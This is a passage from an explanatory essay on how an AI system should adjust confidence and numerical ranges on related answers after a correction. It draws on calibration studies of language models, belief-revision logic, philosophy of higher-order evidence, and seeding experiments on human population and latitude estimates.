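m₂ − ρ√(m₁m₂(1 − m₂)/(1 − m₁))

In an example where ρ is 0.1, the assistant starts out 80% confident in a related answer. If it was 60% sure of the first answer and got it wrong, its confidence in the related one falls to 75%. If it was 95% sure, its confidence falls to 63%. If it instead gets the first answer right, its confidence in the related one rises to 83% if it was 60% sure, but only to 81% if it was 95% sure, because it already expected to be right.

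The formula assumes that the correction is certainly true, which matters most when the assistant was confident. Suppose the user's source judges answers correctly nine times out of ten. If the assistant was 95% sure and the source contradicts it, there is still a 68% chance that the assistant was right, and confidence in the related answer should fall only to 0.75. If the assistant was 60% sure, it should fall to 0.76. A confirmed error is much stronger evidence against other answers when the assistant was confident, but with a source this fallible, confidence in the related answer ends up almost the same in both cases.

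The confidence levels also limit which values of ρ are possible. If the assistant is 95% sure of one answer and 80% sure of another, their correlation can't exceed 0.46. At that value, if the first answer is wrong, the second is certainly wrong too, and any higher correlation would require a negative probability. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues give the example of two events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, whose correlation must lie between −0.327 and 0.763. When someone enters a correlation outside the limits, their method returns the nearest possible result. For two answers with the same confidence p of at least one half, *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017) gives a range from −(1 − p)/p to 1. At 90% confidence, ρ can therefore be anywhere from −0.11 to 1.

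These limits are a reason not to use one ρ for every pair of answers. With ρ at 0.1, an error on an answer held at 99% would halve confidence in the related answer, from 0.80 to 0.40. That drop may be right for an assistant that is almost never wrong when it states 99%. If the assistant is often wrong at 99%, that figure overstates its accuracy, and m₁ should instead be its actual success rate on answers it holds at 99%.

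### Widening a numerical range

Population estimates are rarely exactly right, so the size of the error matters too. The model here, unlike the shared-bias one, treats the usual size of errors as unknown and assumes no common direction. Each error follows a bell curve centred on zero. The assistant has a stated deviation s, its best figure for how large the errors usually are, and a prior strength ν, which says how many past errors that figure is worth. After the user reveals an error of e, the new stated deviation s′ is given by

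s′² = (νs² + e²) / (ν + 1)

This is a weighted average of the old squared deviation and the new squared error. *Epistemic Modeling Uncertainty of Rapid Neural Network Ensembles for Adaptive Learning* (2023) uses the same family of models, but with the centre also unknown, and calls ν the strength of the prior variance.

If the stated deviation is 10% and the strength is 4, an error of 20% widens the deviation to √((400 + 400)/5), or 12.6%. An error of 5% narrows it to 9.2%.

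| Error on the checked figure | New deviation, strength 1 | Strength 4 | Strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1% | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 9.2% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 20.0% | 13.1% |

At every strength, the break-even point is an error equal to the stated deviation. A larger error widens the ranges on the other figures, and a smaller one narrows them. The figures themselves do not change, so Eastfield remains at 550,000. With a strength of 4, about 63% of checks should fall below the break-even point. An assistant that widens its ranges after bad misses but never narrows them after good results will end up with ranges too wide to be useful.

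In this model, the stated deviation is smaller than the standard deviation, because the assistant is unsure how large its errors are and must allow for more big ones than a bell curve would. *On Consistent Bayesian Inference from Synthetic Data* (2023) gives the average variance as ν/(ν − 2) times s², where ν is the strength, which must be above 2, and s is the stated deviation. At a strength of 4 this doubles the variance, so a stated deviation of 10% corresponds to a standard deviation of 14.1%, and the 95% range is about ±28% instead of ±20%. That range starts to widen only when a check finds an error above about 13.5%, because each check also makes the assistant a little surer of how large its errors are.

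A single freak error can make the formula overstate the uncertainty in other estimates. If the assistant dropped a zero and gave a city of 600,000 people as 60,000, the error would be 900% of the estimate, and the stated deviation for every other city would jump from 10% to about 400%. Because a dropped zero usually affects only one figure, the assistant should correct that figure and leave the error out of the calculation.

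### How good the ranges are to begin with

How an assistant should adjust its ranges after a miss depends on whether they were reliable before it. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable models' ranges are, using 178 statistics that the models were unlikely to have seen in print. The statistics came from three datasets, on American health (NHANES), jobs (Glassdoor) and company finance (PitchBook), filtered by up to three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of US adults with diabetes and blood mercury within a certain range. Six models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba had to give a probability distribution for each statistic.

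The estimates were about as accurate as a sample of five data points from the group in question. For o4-mini, one of the better models, the estimate was closer to the truth than a five-point sample on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the job questions. On the health and job questions, over 80% of true values fell within two standard deviations of the best models' estimates, compared with 95% for a bell curve. On the finance questions, it took three standard deviations to cover that many. Overall, the models were overconfident on finance and health and underconfident on jobs. Models tended to make larger errors where they gave wider ranges on the health questions, but not reliably on the finance or job questions. Changing the prompt, the way of asking or the amount of reasoning made no important difference.

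In a 2026 study, Hobor and colleagues found the larger problem when they asked models 400 questions and requested an estimate with a 95% range for each. The questions came in equal numbers from the same health survey, the same jobs site, a personality survey and a set of national health statistics. Bigger models did better, but the ranges from Claude Opus 4.5 still contained the truth only 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning widened the ranges somewhat but didn't make them contain the truth significantly more often.

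It's hard to say why the two studies differ so much. They used different models, and giving the parameters of a distribution may encourage more caution than giving a lower and an upper limit. The direction of the errors also differed. Renda and colleagues found that models overestimated in all three subjects, while the models Hobor and colleagues tested guessed far too low on the health survey. So an assistant that gets a question like these wrong has more reason to widen its other ranges than to shift its other estimates, unless it knows which way it errs on that kind of question.

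Newer models' stated confidence can still be unreliable. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), Zou and Liu asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly each feature in a dataset affects an outcome, such as the sale price of a house. The models' 95% ranges contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true values, and Zou and Liu advise against treating the ranges as measures of uncertainty at all. Results for right-or-wrong answers are also mixed. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but every model it tested was overconfident when predicting dates or answering yes or no.

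Asking a model for a more cautious range may not help. Epstein and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the truth almost exactly as often as its 99% ranges. They suggest that a model draws on only some of the possibilities and leaves out the extremes, whatever confidence level the user asks for. If so, an assistant widening its ranges after a miss should multiply their width instead of raising the confidence level.

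The multiple for widening ranges can be calculated from questions with known answers. Hobor and colleagues measured how far the true values lay from the estimates, in units of each range's width, and then widened new ranges by the multiple that would have made 95% of the old ranges contain the true value. In most cases, this brought coverage close to the promised 95%. They describe the ranges as two to five times wider, but their formula extends each range by that multiple of its original width on both sides of the estimate, so the new ranges are four to ten times as wide. The method needs at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, far more than one correction provides.

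Zou and Liu kept the models' estimates but used a small sample of real data to decide how far to trust them. In a test where the true effects were random, which made the model's knowledge useless, this cut the harm from its estimates to about a quarter. On three datasets where the estimates were good, predictions were only 0.5% to 2.5% worse than when using the model's own stated uncertainty.

### What the first miss then means

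Suppose a user asks an AI for 95% ranges. The user thinks the ranges either contain the truth 95% of the time, as stated, or are far too narrow and contain it 30% of the time. The table shows how checking the first range should change the user's confidence that the next one contains the truth.

| Initial belief that the ranges are honest | Before any check | After a miss | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
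| 95% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

A user who trusts the ranges should react strongly to the first miss, but a user who knows how poorly such ranges have done in tests should hardly react, because they expected a miss.

The same holds for the assistant. Its range for Northport implied a deviation of 5%, but its figure was 20% too low. If the assistant trusts its own ranges and gives them a strength of 4, the miss doubles the deviation for the other nine cities to 10%. But suppose its 95% ranges have contained the truth 44% of the time, the best result in the study by Hobor and colleagues. On a bell curve, such ranges are too narrow by a factor of about 3.4, so the deviation should have been about 16.8% before the user's correction. The Northport error is only slightly larger than that, and it raises the deviation only to 17.5%. The overconfident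 assistant's ranges are therefore still too narrow after it doubles them.

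## How can you tell which beliefs share the cause of the error?

The size of a correction can be a good clue to why the original figure was wrong. Suppose an assistant lists ten distances between towns in kilometres, and the user corrects one of them from 100 to 161. One hundred miles is 161 kilometres, so the assistant may have taken a figure in miles and labelled it as kilometres. The other nine figures would then probably be too low by the same factor. But a random error can also produce that ratio, in which case the other nine are probably fine.

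### Working back from an error to its cause

We can compare the two explanations by counting cases. Suppose lists like this one contain 10,000 errors, of which 5% are unit mix-ups and the rest are random slips. In all 500 mix-ups, the true figure is about 1.61 times the listed one. If 1% of the 9,500 slips happen to give a ratio this close to 1.61, that adds 95 matching errors. Unit mix-ups then account for 500 of the 595 matching errors, or 84%, so the whole list is suspect.

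A correction to 130 would almost rule out a unit mix-up. The assistant would have had to confuse the units and also start from a figure in miles that was about a quarter too high, which is plausible only if the list consists of rough guesses.

The 84% depends on how exact the match is. If the user had said only that the distance was "about 60% longer", perhaps one slip in ten would fit, and the probability of a mix-up would be 34%. An assistant can imagine a cause to fit almost any number, but if that cause accounts for one error in a thousand, even an exact match raises its probability to only 9%.

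The ratio also doesn't show which of the two figures has the wrong unit. If the list was meant to be in miles and the user checked it against a table in kilometres, the same 100 and 161 would appear, and all ten of the assistant's figures could be right.

### Checking a second entry

Some mix-ups affect only one entry, such as when the assistant took that distance from a British website and the rest from elsewhere. If four in five mix-ups affect the whole list, then after the first correction there is a 67% chance that the whole list is in miles, a 17% chance that only the corrected entry was, and a 16% chance that the error was a random slip.

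Another entry on the list is 250 km. The true distance has a 67% chance of being 402 km and a 33% chance of being about 250 km. The probability-weighted average is 352 km, which is almost certainly wrong. A partial shift made sense in the model for the ten cities because the shared bias could have any size. Here the assistant should give both possible values or ask the user to check one more entry.

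If the second entry turns out to be 402 km, the probability that the whole list is in miles rises above 99%, because two unrelated errors are very unlikely to have the same unusual ratio. If 250 km turns out to be right, the whole list can't be in miles. The assistant still won't know whether the first error was a slip or a single figure in miles, since the two are about equally likely, but in either case it should leave the other eight entries alone.

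### Which entries belong together

The second check is less decisive if a mix-up can affect only part of the list. Suppose five of the distances came from a British road atlas and five from a French one, and the corrected entry is one of the British five. Checking another British entry shows whether the problem extends beyond the first entry, while checking a French one shows whether it extends beyond the British atlas. If the French entry is right, the other four British entries may still be wrong.

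Entries can have more in common than a source, and different kinds of group tend to produce different patterns of error:

| What the entries share | Possible cause of error | Likely pattern in the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Miles labelled as kilometres | The same ratio every time |
| Date | Populations have grown since | Mostly too low, and more so for older figures |
| Method | Straight-line distances instead of road distances | Always too low, by varying amounts |
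| Topic | Poor knowledge of the region | Errors in both directions |

An AI should widen its ranges if its errors go in both directions, and shift its estimates if they follow one of the other patterns. A language model often can't trace a figure to its source text, so it may have to rely on visible features such as the topic, country or date.

Every estimate also belongs to many groups. Northport's population belongs with figures about its country, figures about large cities and perhaps figures from an old census. A hierarchical model can give each group its own bias, including nested groups, but someone first has to choose the groups.

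### Learning which groups share errors

Experience can show which groups matter. In an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each holds only black marbles or only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. That marble is good evidence that the whole bag is black, because the marbles in each earlier bag were all the same colour. Goodman called a general belief like "each bag's marbles are all one colour" an overhypothesis.

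*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) turned the idea into a hierarchical model. Each bag has its own mix of colours. The parameter β describes the average mix across all bags, and α describes how mixed the individual bags tend to be. A small α means that most bags are nearly all one colour. With two colours, this is the beta-binomial model again, with α as the prior strength, so the correlation between two marbles from the same bag is 1/(α + 1). The learner estimates α from the bags and so learns the correlation.

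People seem to reason in a similar way. In a 1983 experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, people imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar Pacific island tribe, the Barratos, who was brown-skinned and obese. They estimated that most Barratos were brown-skinned but that far fewer were obese. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 other tribes in which skin colour was uniform and obesity varied. Given one member of a new tribe, the model predicted that 99% of the tribe would have the same skin colour, but it needed data on many more members to predict that most were obese. A version that couldn't learn α predicted 75% for skin colour and treated obesity the same way. In a list of distances, a wrong unit is like skin colour because one case suggests many others, while a typing slip is more like obesity.

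The model also shows how best to spread a limited number of checks. A learner who can draw 64 marbles learns the most about whether bags are uniform by taking two from each of 32 bags. Taking 32 from each of two bags reveals a lot about those two but little about the others, and taking one from each of 64 bags reveals nothing about uniformity.

A user can directly estimate the correlation between errors in the same source by checking two entries from each of many sources. Say the user checks 100 sources and finds 20 errors in the 200 entries. If errors were independent, about 18 sources would have one wrong entry and one source would have two. Suppose instead that ten sources have one wrong entry and five have two. The estimated correlation is 1 − 10/18, or 0.44. Half of the 20 wrong entries come from a source whose other entry is also wrong, so after finding one error, the user's confidence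 in that source's other entry should fall from 0.90 to 0.50.

An extended version of the model by Kemp and colleagues also learns which categories belong to the same kind. Given two examples from each of four categories, it separated solid objects, which have a typical shape, from substances, which have a typical material. The model is biased toward few kinds but adds more if the data support them.

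But children didn't always learn as the model predicts. In a study by Linda Smith and colleagues, toddlers used pairs of same-shaped objects to learn that shape matters in new categories too, but only if the experimenter gave each pair a name. Kemp and colleagues suggest that, without the names, the children may not have realised that the two objects in a pair belonged together. If so, examples of a shared property don't help a learner much unless the learner can tell which examples belong together.

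### Minimal change

Logicians who study belief revision usually ask instead what someone must give up to remain consistent. The dominant theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, together with everything that follows from them. To accept a correction, the person removes enough beliefs that the set no longer implies the old claim, then adds the new one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), they should give up beliefs only when they have to, and then as few as possible.

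On this view, changing Northport's population to 600,000 is no reason to change Eastfield's, because the two figures don't contradict each other. When beliefs do conflict, logic alone often doesn't determine which one to give up. *Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives the example of a database containing the claims that all European swans are white, that a trapped bird is a swan, that it comes from Sweden and that Sweden is in Europe. The bird turns out to be black, so at least one claim is false. Gärdenfors proposes ranking beliefs by how entrenched they are, which is roughly how useful they are for explaining things, and keeping a law of nature over a single fact. If an assistant believes that all its figures come from a recent census, it could respond to the Northport error by giving up that belief. AGM allows this, but it doesn't give the probability that the census is old.

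What a belief rests on also matters. In the Encyclopedia entry's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, whereas Bob believes that she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob doesn't, even though they started with the same beliefs. Models that store only a person's basic beliefs, and derive the rest from them, can represent this difference directly.

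One AGM rule, Recovery, can give a bad result when a source turns out to be unreliable. It requires that if someone gives up a belief and later accepts it again, every belief lost with it comes back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing she had any children. When a reliable source later confirms that she had a child, Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for that was the novel.

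John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of counter-evidence handles such cases better. In an example from *Defeasible Reasoning*, an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white. His report is a rebutting defeater for the belief that all swans are white, meaning a reason to think the belief is false. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason to believe Herbert's report without giving a reason to think the report is false.

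The user's census figure rebuts the assistant's figure for Northport. News that its source was unreliable would undercut the assistant's figure for Eastfield, and would usually be a reason to widen the range without moving the estimate. Learning that a list is in miles both undercuts and rebuts, because it removes the support for 250 km and supports 402 km instead.

### The preface paradox

An assistant can expect some of its answers to be wrong and still have good reason to believe each one. *The paradox of the preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every claim in a book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. Both attitudes are reasonable, but the claims and the admission can't all be true. In AGM, believing each claim commits the author to believing that all of them are true. Accepting the admission would therefore force the author to drop at least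 one claim, without indicating which.

If beliefs are treated as probabilities, an author can be confident in each claim in a book and still admit in the preface that the book probably contains errors. Suppose the book makes 300 claims and the author is 99% sure of each. The author should expect three errors. If the errors are independent, there is only a 5% chance that the book has none, so the admission follows from the author's confidence in the claims.

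What the author should do when a reader checks one claim at random and finds it wrong depends on the error correlation:

| Error correlation ρ | Chance that all 300 claims are right | Confidence in each other claim after the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.99 |
| 0.09 | 71% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 99% | 0 |

The expected number of errors is three in every row. If the errors are independent, the author has almost certainly made some, and finding one is no reason to doubt the other claims. If every claim rests on one archive that may be forged, the book is probably free of errors, but a single error would discredit all of it.

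### Evidence about one's own reasoning

A correction can also cast doubt on how the assistant reasons, even if its sources are good. Philosophers call evidence about the quality of one's own thinking higher-order evidence. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* gives the example of someone who draws a conclusion from statistical evidence and then learns that they are bad at statistics.

The best-known case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* is about a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her evidence strongly supports this. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where a lack of oxygen can impair pilots' reasoning without their noticing, and where they get such calculations right only half the time. Should she become less confident that she has enough fuel, even though the altitude has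 nothing to do with how much is in the tank?

Many philosophers think she should. Under what Roger White calls the Calibration Rule, her confidence should equal the reliability she would have expected beforehand, which is 50%. This means treating herself as an instrument with a known error rate. *On treating oneself and others as thermometers* (White 2009) explores the difficulties with this idea. She also has to set her own calculation aside. Otherwise she could argue that the gauges show she has enough fuel, that she concluded she does, and that the altitude therefore can't have affected her.

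A common objection is that this makes it too easy to be rational. A pilot who got the calculation wrong and one who got it right would both end up 50% confident in their own answers, and both would count as rational. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz defend a version in which a pilot should be 50% confident in the answer the evidence favours, even if the pilot reached a different one.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that Aisha's evidence still supports her conclusion. If the readings logically imply that she has enough fuel, they still imply it after she checks her altitude. If there is a rule that people should believe what their evidence implies, Aisha would need an exception to it to give up her belief, and evidence of impaired reasoning could cast doubt on the exception too. Either each exception needs another, without end, or they stop at a rule that no such doubt can override. Lasonen-Aarnio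 asks why, if some rules are immune to doubt, the first one can't be. On her view, Aisha can be confident about the fuel and still doubt that her evidence supports her conclusion.

Michael Titelbaum also thinks that sound reasoning keeps its authority, but he regards that combination of beliefs as irrational. In his phrase, "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". A fully rational Aisha would be confident about the fuel and know that her evidence supports that confidence.

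Both positions have drawbacks. Horowitz points out that if Aisha could keep her confidence through many such flights, she could count each conclusion as correct and give herself an excellent track record without checking any of them. Titelbaum's view seems to let her set off across the Pacific with passengers while dismissing a serious warning. David Christensen thinks that Aisha faces conflicting requirements, and that becoming less confident is the best she can do. Miriam Schoenfield compares the problem to planning for someone who is always late. If they need to leave at 10:30, it may be best for them to plan to leave at 10, even though "leave at 10:30" would be the better plan if they followed it exactly.

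### What a hierarchical model can settle

With a hierarchical model, you can calculate how much to revise related beliefs, which you can't do with the principle of minimal change. The model also explains why an error that barely affects the credibility of one book's other claims can discredit the rest of another book.

The formula for confidence after a miss, however, assumes one side's view in the dispute about Aisha. It uses the assistant's average accuracy and the error correlation but ignores the reasoning behind each answer, so it treats the assistant as White's thermometer. Someone who accepts this can calculate how far confidence should fall, but Lasonen-Aarnio and Titelbaum would object to that assumption.

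Standard probability theory doesn't help much here, because it gives anything that follows logically from known facts a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. The hierarchical model avoids this by instead giving a probability to the claim that the assistant's answer is right. This is sensible for a fallible system whose reasoning nobody has checked. If the answer is a sum, the assistant can redo it with a calculator, which gives better evidence than its track record.

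Anyone using the model also has to choose the group. If pilots at Aisha's altitude are right 50% of the time but pilots with oxygen masks are right 95% of the time, her confidence should depend on whether she is wearing one. Philosophers who favour calibration face the same problem when they decide which facts about a person's reasoning count towards its reliability.

### What people give up

In experiments, people usually look for an explanation and change more than consistency requires. In *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) gave 62 people nine short puzzles. One puzzle contained three conflicting claims: worried people find it difficult to concentrate, Alice was worried, and Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate. Rejecting the claim that Alice was worried would be enough to remove the conflict. But in 83% of the answers that could be classified, people gave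 explanations that changed a general rule instead, for example by suggesting that some people cope well with worry.

In a second experiment, 60 people received an explanation of this kind, said to come from a trustworthy source, and said which statements they would keep, change or drop. In 92% of the classified answers, they changed a rule or more than two statements. This is partly to be expected, since the explanations were exceptions to the rules.

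It is also debatable whether changing a rule is the bigger change. Vasileiou and Yeoh count it as bigger because a rule supports conclusions about many other people. But a rule about worry that makes an exception for people who cope well is still useful for everyone else. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* that rejecting the rule and rejecting the fact are equally good under one standard version of the theory.

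Their follow-up avoids part of this problem by replacing each general rule with several statements about specific cases and counting the changes. People changed more statements than necessary in 67% of the classified answers. They made an average of 2.14 changes in the simpler puzzles and 2.87 in the harder ones when one would have been enough, and 3.81 when two would have been enough.

These people may have been right to make more changes than they had to. If coping strategies explain why Alice could concentrate, they may well help other worried people too. But the puzzles contain no information about how common such strategies are, so we can't tell how many changes would have been too many.

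## How do people revise related estimates after learning a true value?

The puzzle about Alice has no correct number of changes, but researchers can check estimates of populations or distances against the true values. Psychologists use a method called seeding to study how people generalise from learning such values. People estimate a long list of quantities, learn the true values of a few (the seeds), then estimate the list again. Researchers mainly look at whether and how the estimates of the other quantities change.

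### Range and order

In *Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation*, Brown and Siegler (1991) asked 24 Carnegie Mellon students to estimate the populations of 99 countries. The students then memorised the true populations of 24 of them and estimated all 99 again. For the other 75 countries, the students' median errors fell from an average of 20.9 million people to 10.9 million.

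However, the students hardly improved at telling which countries had more people. The rank correlation between their estimates and the true populations (1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for no relation) rose from 0.40 to 0.43, which could be chance.

Brown and Siegler (1993) had expected both measures to improve. In *Metrics and Mappings*, they concluded that an estimate draws on two kinds of knowledge: metric knowledge, about the range of populations that countries have, and mapping knowledge, about where a particular country falls within that range. Someone who knows the correct populations of ten cities but matches them to the wrong cities has good metric knowledge and poor mapping knowledge. Someone who ranks the cities correctly but makes every figure far too low has good mapping knowledge and poor metric knowledge. The usual measures don't separate the two very well. In a 2025 conference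 abstract, the psychologist David Izydorczyk notes that researchers typically judge metric knowledge by the gap between each estimate and its true value, but that gap also grows when someone gets the order wrong.

In the shared-bias model, a wrong idea of the range is a shared error, while misplacing one country within it is mostly an item error. With 24 corrections and an error correlation of 0.5, the model attributes 96% of the average error to the shared bias, so the students should have removed nearly all of it. They do seem to have made large corrections. The further their original estimates were too high or too low, the more they revised them in the opposite direction, with a correlation of 0.98. Some of that would happen without any seeds, because people who guess unusually high once tend to guess lower the next time.

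The order was harder to change because the students relied on how much they knew about each country. Learning that Japan has 120 million people limits how high someone will guess for Malaysia, but a person who has heard little about Malaysia may still assume that it's small. Familiarity uniquely explained 35% of the variation in estimates before the students learned the seeds and 42% afterwards.

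Brown and Siegler then tried to change the order of the estimates by choosing the seeds, the true populations that students were given, more carefully. They knew from earlier work that students tended to think small European countries had large populations and large Asian countries had small ones. One group of 20 learned populations that contradicted this belief (Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam). Another 20 learned populations that fitted it (Britain, Italy, West Germany, Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Malaysia). A third group was given no populations. Everyone estimated the populations of 36 countries four times, and the two seeded groups saw two more true populations before each round after the first.

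| Seeds | Median error in round 1 | Median error in round 4 | Ranking of other European and Asian countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the belief | 34.5 million | 18.5 million | Improved |
| Fitted the belief | 35.6 million | 24.0 million | Got worse |
| None | 27.9 million | 34.5 million | No change |

All the seed values were true, but the ones that fit the students' mistaken belief made the ranking worse. The students seem to have treated a few hand-picked countries as typical of their continents. A hierarchical model that treated such corrections as a random sample would make the same error.

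Neither set of seeds changed how the students ranked countries in Africa and Latin America, where they had learned no populations. But Brown and Siegler found no significant difference between these regions and the seeded ones in how much the errors shrank. The students apparently applied what they had learned about the range of populations to the rest of the world, but used what they had learned about the order only within Europe and Asia. Brown and Siegler (1996) also reported in *Long-term benefits of seeding the knowledge base* that the improvement can last.

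### Moving southern Europe

Geography adds a complication because places have fixed positions relative to each other. In *Reasoning About Geography*, Friedman and Brown (2000) describe how someone might reason that Greece is warm and warm countries tend to be near the equator, and so estimate that Athens is at 15° north, when it is actually at 38°. The same reasoning would put Rome, Madrid and Naples too far south, so the belief about climate is a shared source of error, even though it is roughly true.

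Their first experiment, with 60 students at the University of Alberta, suggested that people divide Europe into a northern and central part and a Mediterranean part. The students placed Rome, Madrid, Lisbon and Athens much too far south. But they grouped Marseille and Nice with Paris, presumably because they thought of France as a northern country. So the students' groupings depended on their beliefs about countries as well as on where the cities were.

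In the second experiment, another 60 students estimated the latitudes of 22 European and 22 African cities. Five of the European cities were southern (Madrid, Barcelona, Naples, Milan and Rome). Half the students then learned that Lisbon is at 39° north and Athens at 38°. The other half learned almost the same numbers for two African cities, Tunis and Algiers (both 37°). Everyone then estimated the original cities again.

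| Seeds | Region | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon and Athens | Northern and central Europe | 43.4° N | 50.1° N | 14.3° | 10.4° |
| Lisbon and Athens | Southern Europe | 15.1° N | 30.7° N | 27.4° | 11.7° |
| Lisbon and Athens | Africa | 20.4° S | 15.6° S | 28.7° | 26.6° |
| Tunis and Algiers | Northern and central Europe | 46.2° N | 52.6° N | 13.2° | 11.4° |
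| Tunis and Algiers | Southern Europe | 13.7° N | 29.8° N | 29.3° | 16.0° |
| Tunis and Algiers | Africa | 18.4° S | 5.9° S | 24.2° | 23.9° |

The true averages are 53.0° north for northern and central Europe, 41.8° north for southern Europe and 2.1° north for the African cities.

Students who learned the latitudes of Lisbon and Athens moved their estimates for other southern European cities 15.6° north, which reduced the average error from 26.7° too far south to 11.1°. They moved their estimates for African cities by only 4.8°. Students who learned the latitudes of Tunis and Algiers moved their estimates by 12.6° for African cities and 16.1° for southern European ones. The difference between 12.6° and 16.1° was small enough to be chance, so learning about African cities changed estimates for both regions by about the same amount.

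Friedman and Brown explain this by the students' belief that Europe lies north of Africa. The second group had put southern Europe at about 14° north. Once they accepted that Tunis was at 37°, part of Africa would have been north of Spain and Italy unless they moved those countries too. The true latitudes of Lisbon and Athens caused no such conflict, because the students had already placed Africa well south of them. Both groups moved the rest of Europe by only about 6.5°, probably because southern Europe could move a long way north before it reached Germany.

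A seed can therefore shift a whole region, along with its cities, and can also push a neighbouring region out of the way. In a companion paper, Friedman and Brown discuss two principles behind such revisions. Coherence is the tendency to keep the relations between regions consistent, and inertia is the tendency to leave beliefs alone unless something forces a change.

The African estimates also show that a shift in the right direction can leave individual answers about as inaccurate as before. With the African seeds, the cities' average estimated position moved from 20.5° too far south to 8.0° too far south, but the average error barely changed, from 24.2° to 23.9°. The students knew so little about African cities that they placed them within a band of about 40°, although the real cities span nearly 70°.

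Suppose someone estimates that Cairo and Pretoria are both at 18° south. Cairo is actually at 30° north and Pretoria at 26° south, so the estimates are off by 48° and 8°, an average error of 28°. If the person moves both estimates 12° north, the error for Cairo falls to 36° but the error for Pretoria rises to 20°, so the average error is still 28°. The average of the two estimates, however, goes from 20° too far south to only 8° too far south.

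### Did they move the estimates far enough?

After one correction, the shared-bias model would move a related estimate by ρd, where ρ is the error correlation and d is the error on the corrected item. It's hard to compare this prediction with these results because the students hadn't first estimated Lisbon and Athens, so nobody knows how wrong each student would have been about them.

We can roughly compare the students with the model if we assume the students would have placed Lisbon and Athens at about 15° north, where they placed the other southern European cities. The two seeds would then have revealed an average error of about 23°, and the students moved the other cities by two-thirds of that. The model gives the same fraction for two corrections when ρ is 0.5.

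The errors within southern Europe probably had more in common than that. The average error there was 27.4° and the average southward error was 26.7°, so almost every estimate was too far south. A bigger shift would have helped, as the estimates were still 11° too far south afterwards. But the students couldn't see this pattern in their own errors, so they didn't necessarily revise too little given what they knew.

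Another, simpler explanation for the asymmetry between the groups might be that the African seeds revealed a larger error, which should move all estimates further. If the students would have put Tunis and Algiers at their average for Africa, about 18° south, the error was about 55°, more than twice the error assumed for Lisbon and Athens. On these assumptions, the African seeds moved estimates for southern Europe by 29% of the error and the European seeds moved estimates for Africa by 20%, a much smaller difference than 16.1° against 4.8°. However, the students may well have placed Tunis and Algiers further north than the rest of Africa, which would make the difference larger again.

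Learning facts about Africa moved people's estimates for southern Europe at least as far as their estimates for Africa. The size of the surprise doesn't explain this either, and in a model with a separate bias for each region, the estimates for Africa would normally move more. The belief that Europe lies north of Africa does explain it, but a single error correlation can't represent that belief. An assistant revising a list may likewise have to respect facts such as which of two cities is bigger, even if that means changing an estimate it would otherwise leave alone.

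Friedman and Brown also had no group that estimated the cities twice without learning anything in between, so part of each shift could have happened anyway. In Brown and Siegler's unseeded group, estimates also drifted, and the errors grew. Comparing the two seeded groups is safer, and it shows that estimates for African cities moved 7.8° further north in the group given African seeds than in the other. Friedman and Brown didn't measure how sure the students were of their new estimates, so the results don't show whether uncertainty widened.

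### When a correction spreads too far

In a third experiment by Friedman and Brown, a correction made related estimates worse. They asked 120 students to estimate the longitudes of cities in North and South America. Many people imagine South America directly south of North America, but most of it lies further east. The researchers told half the students that the 180° line passes through Fiji and the other half that it passes through the western Aleutian Islands, off Alaska. They then gave each student the true longitude of either Lima or Rio de Janeiro.

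The students with the Fiji line who learned about Rio had first placed North America at 94° west on average, close to the true average of 98°. They had placed South America at 103° west, when the true average was 63°. After learning that Rio is at 43° west, they moved South America 44° east, and their average error there fell from 45° to 21°. But they also moved North America 20° east, apparently to keep the continents aligned, and their average error there rose from 28° to 40°.

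They had good reason to think their map of South America was wrong, but they mistakenly assumed that North America's position depended on it.

Students also relied too much on single cities. Those who learned about Lima, which is at 77° west, moved the average for South America to between 75° and 78°. Lima is near the west coast, so they should have placed most of the continent's cities well to the east of it.

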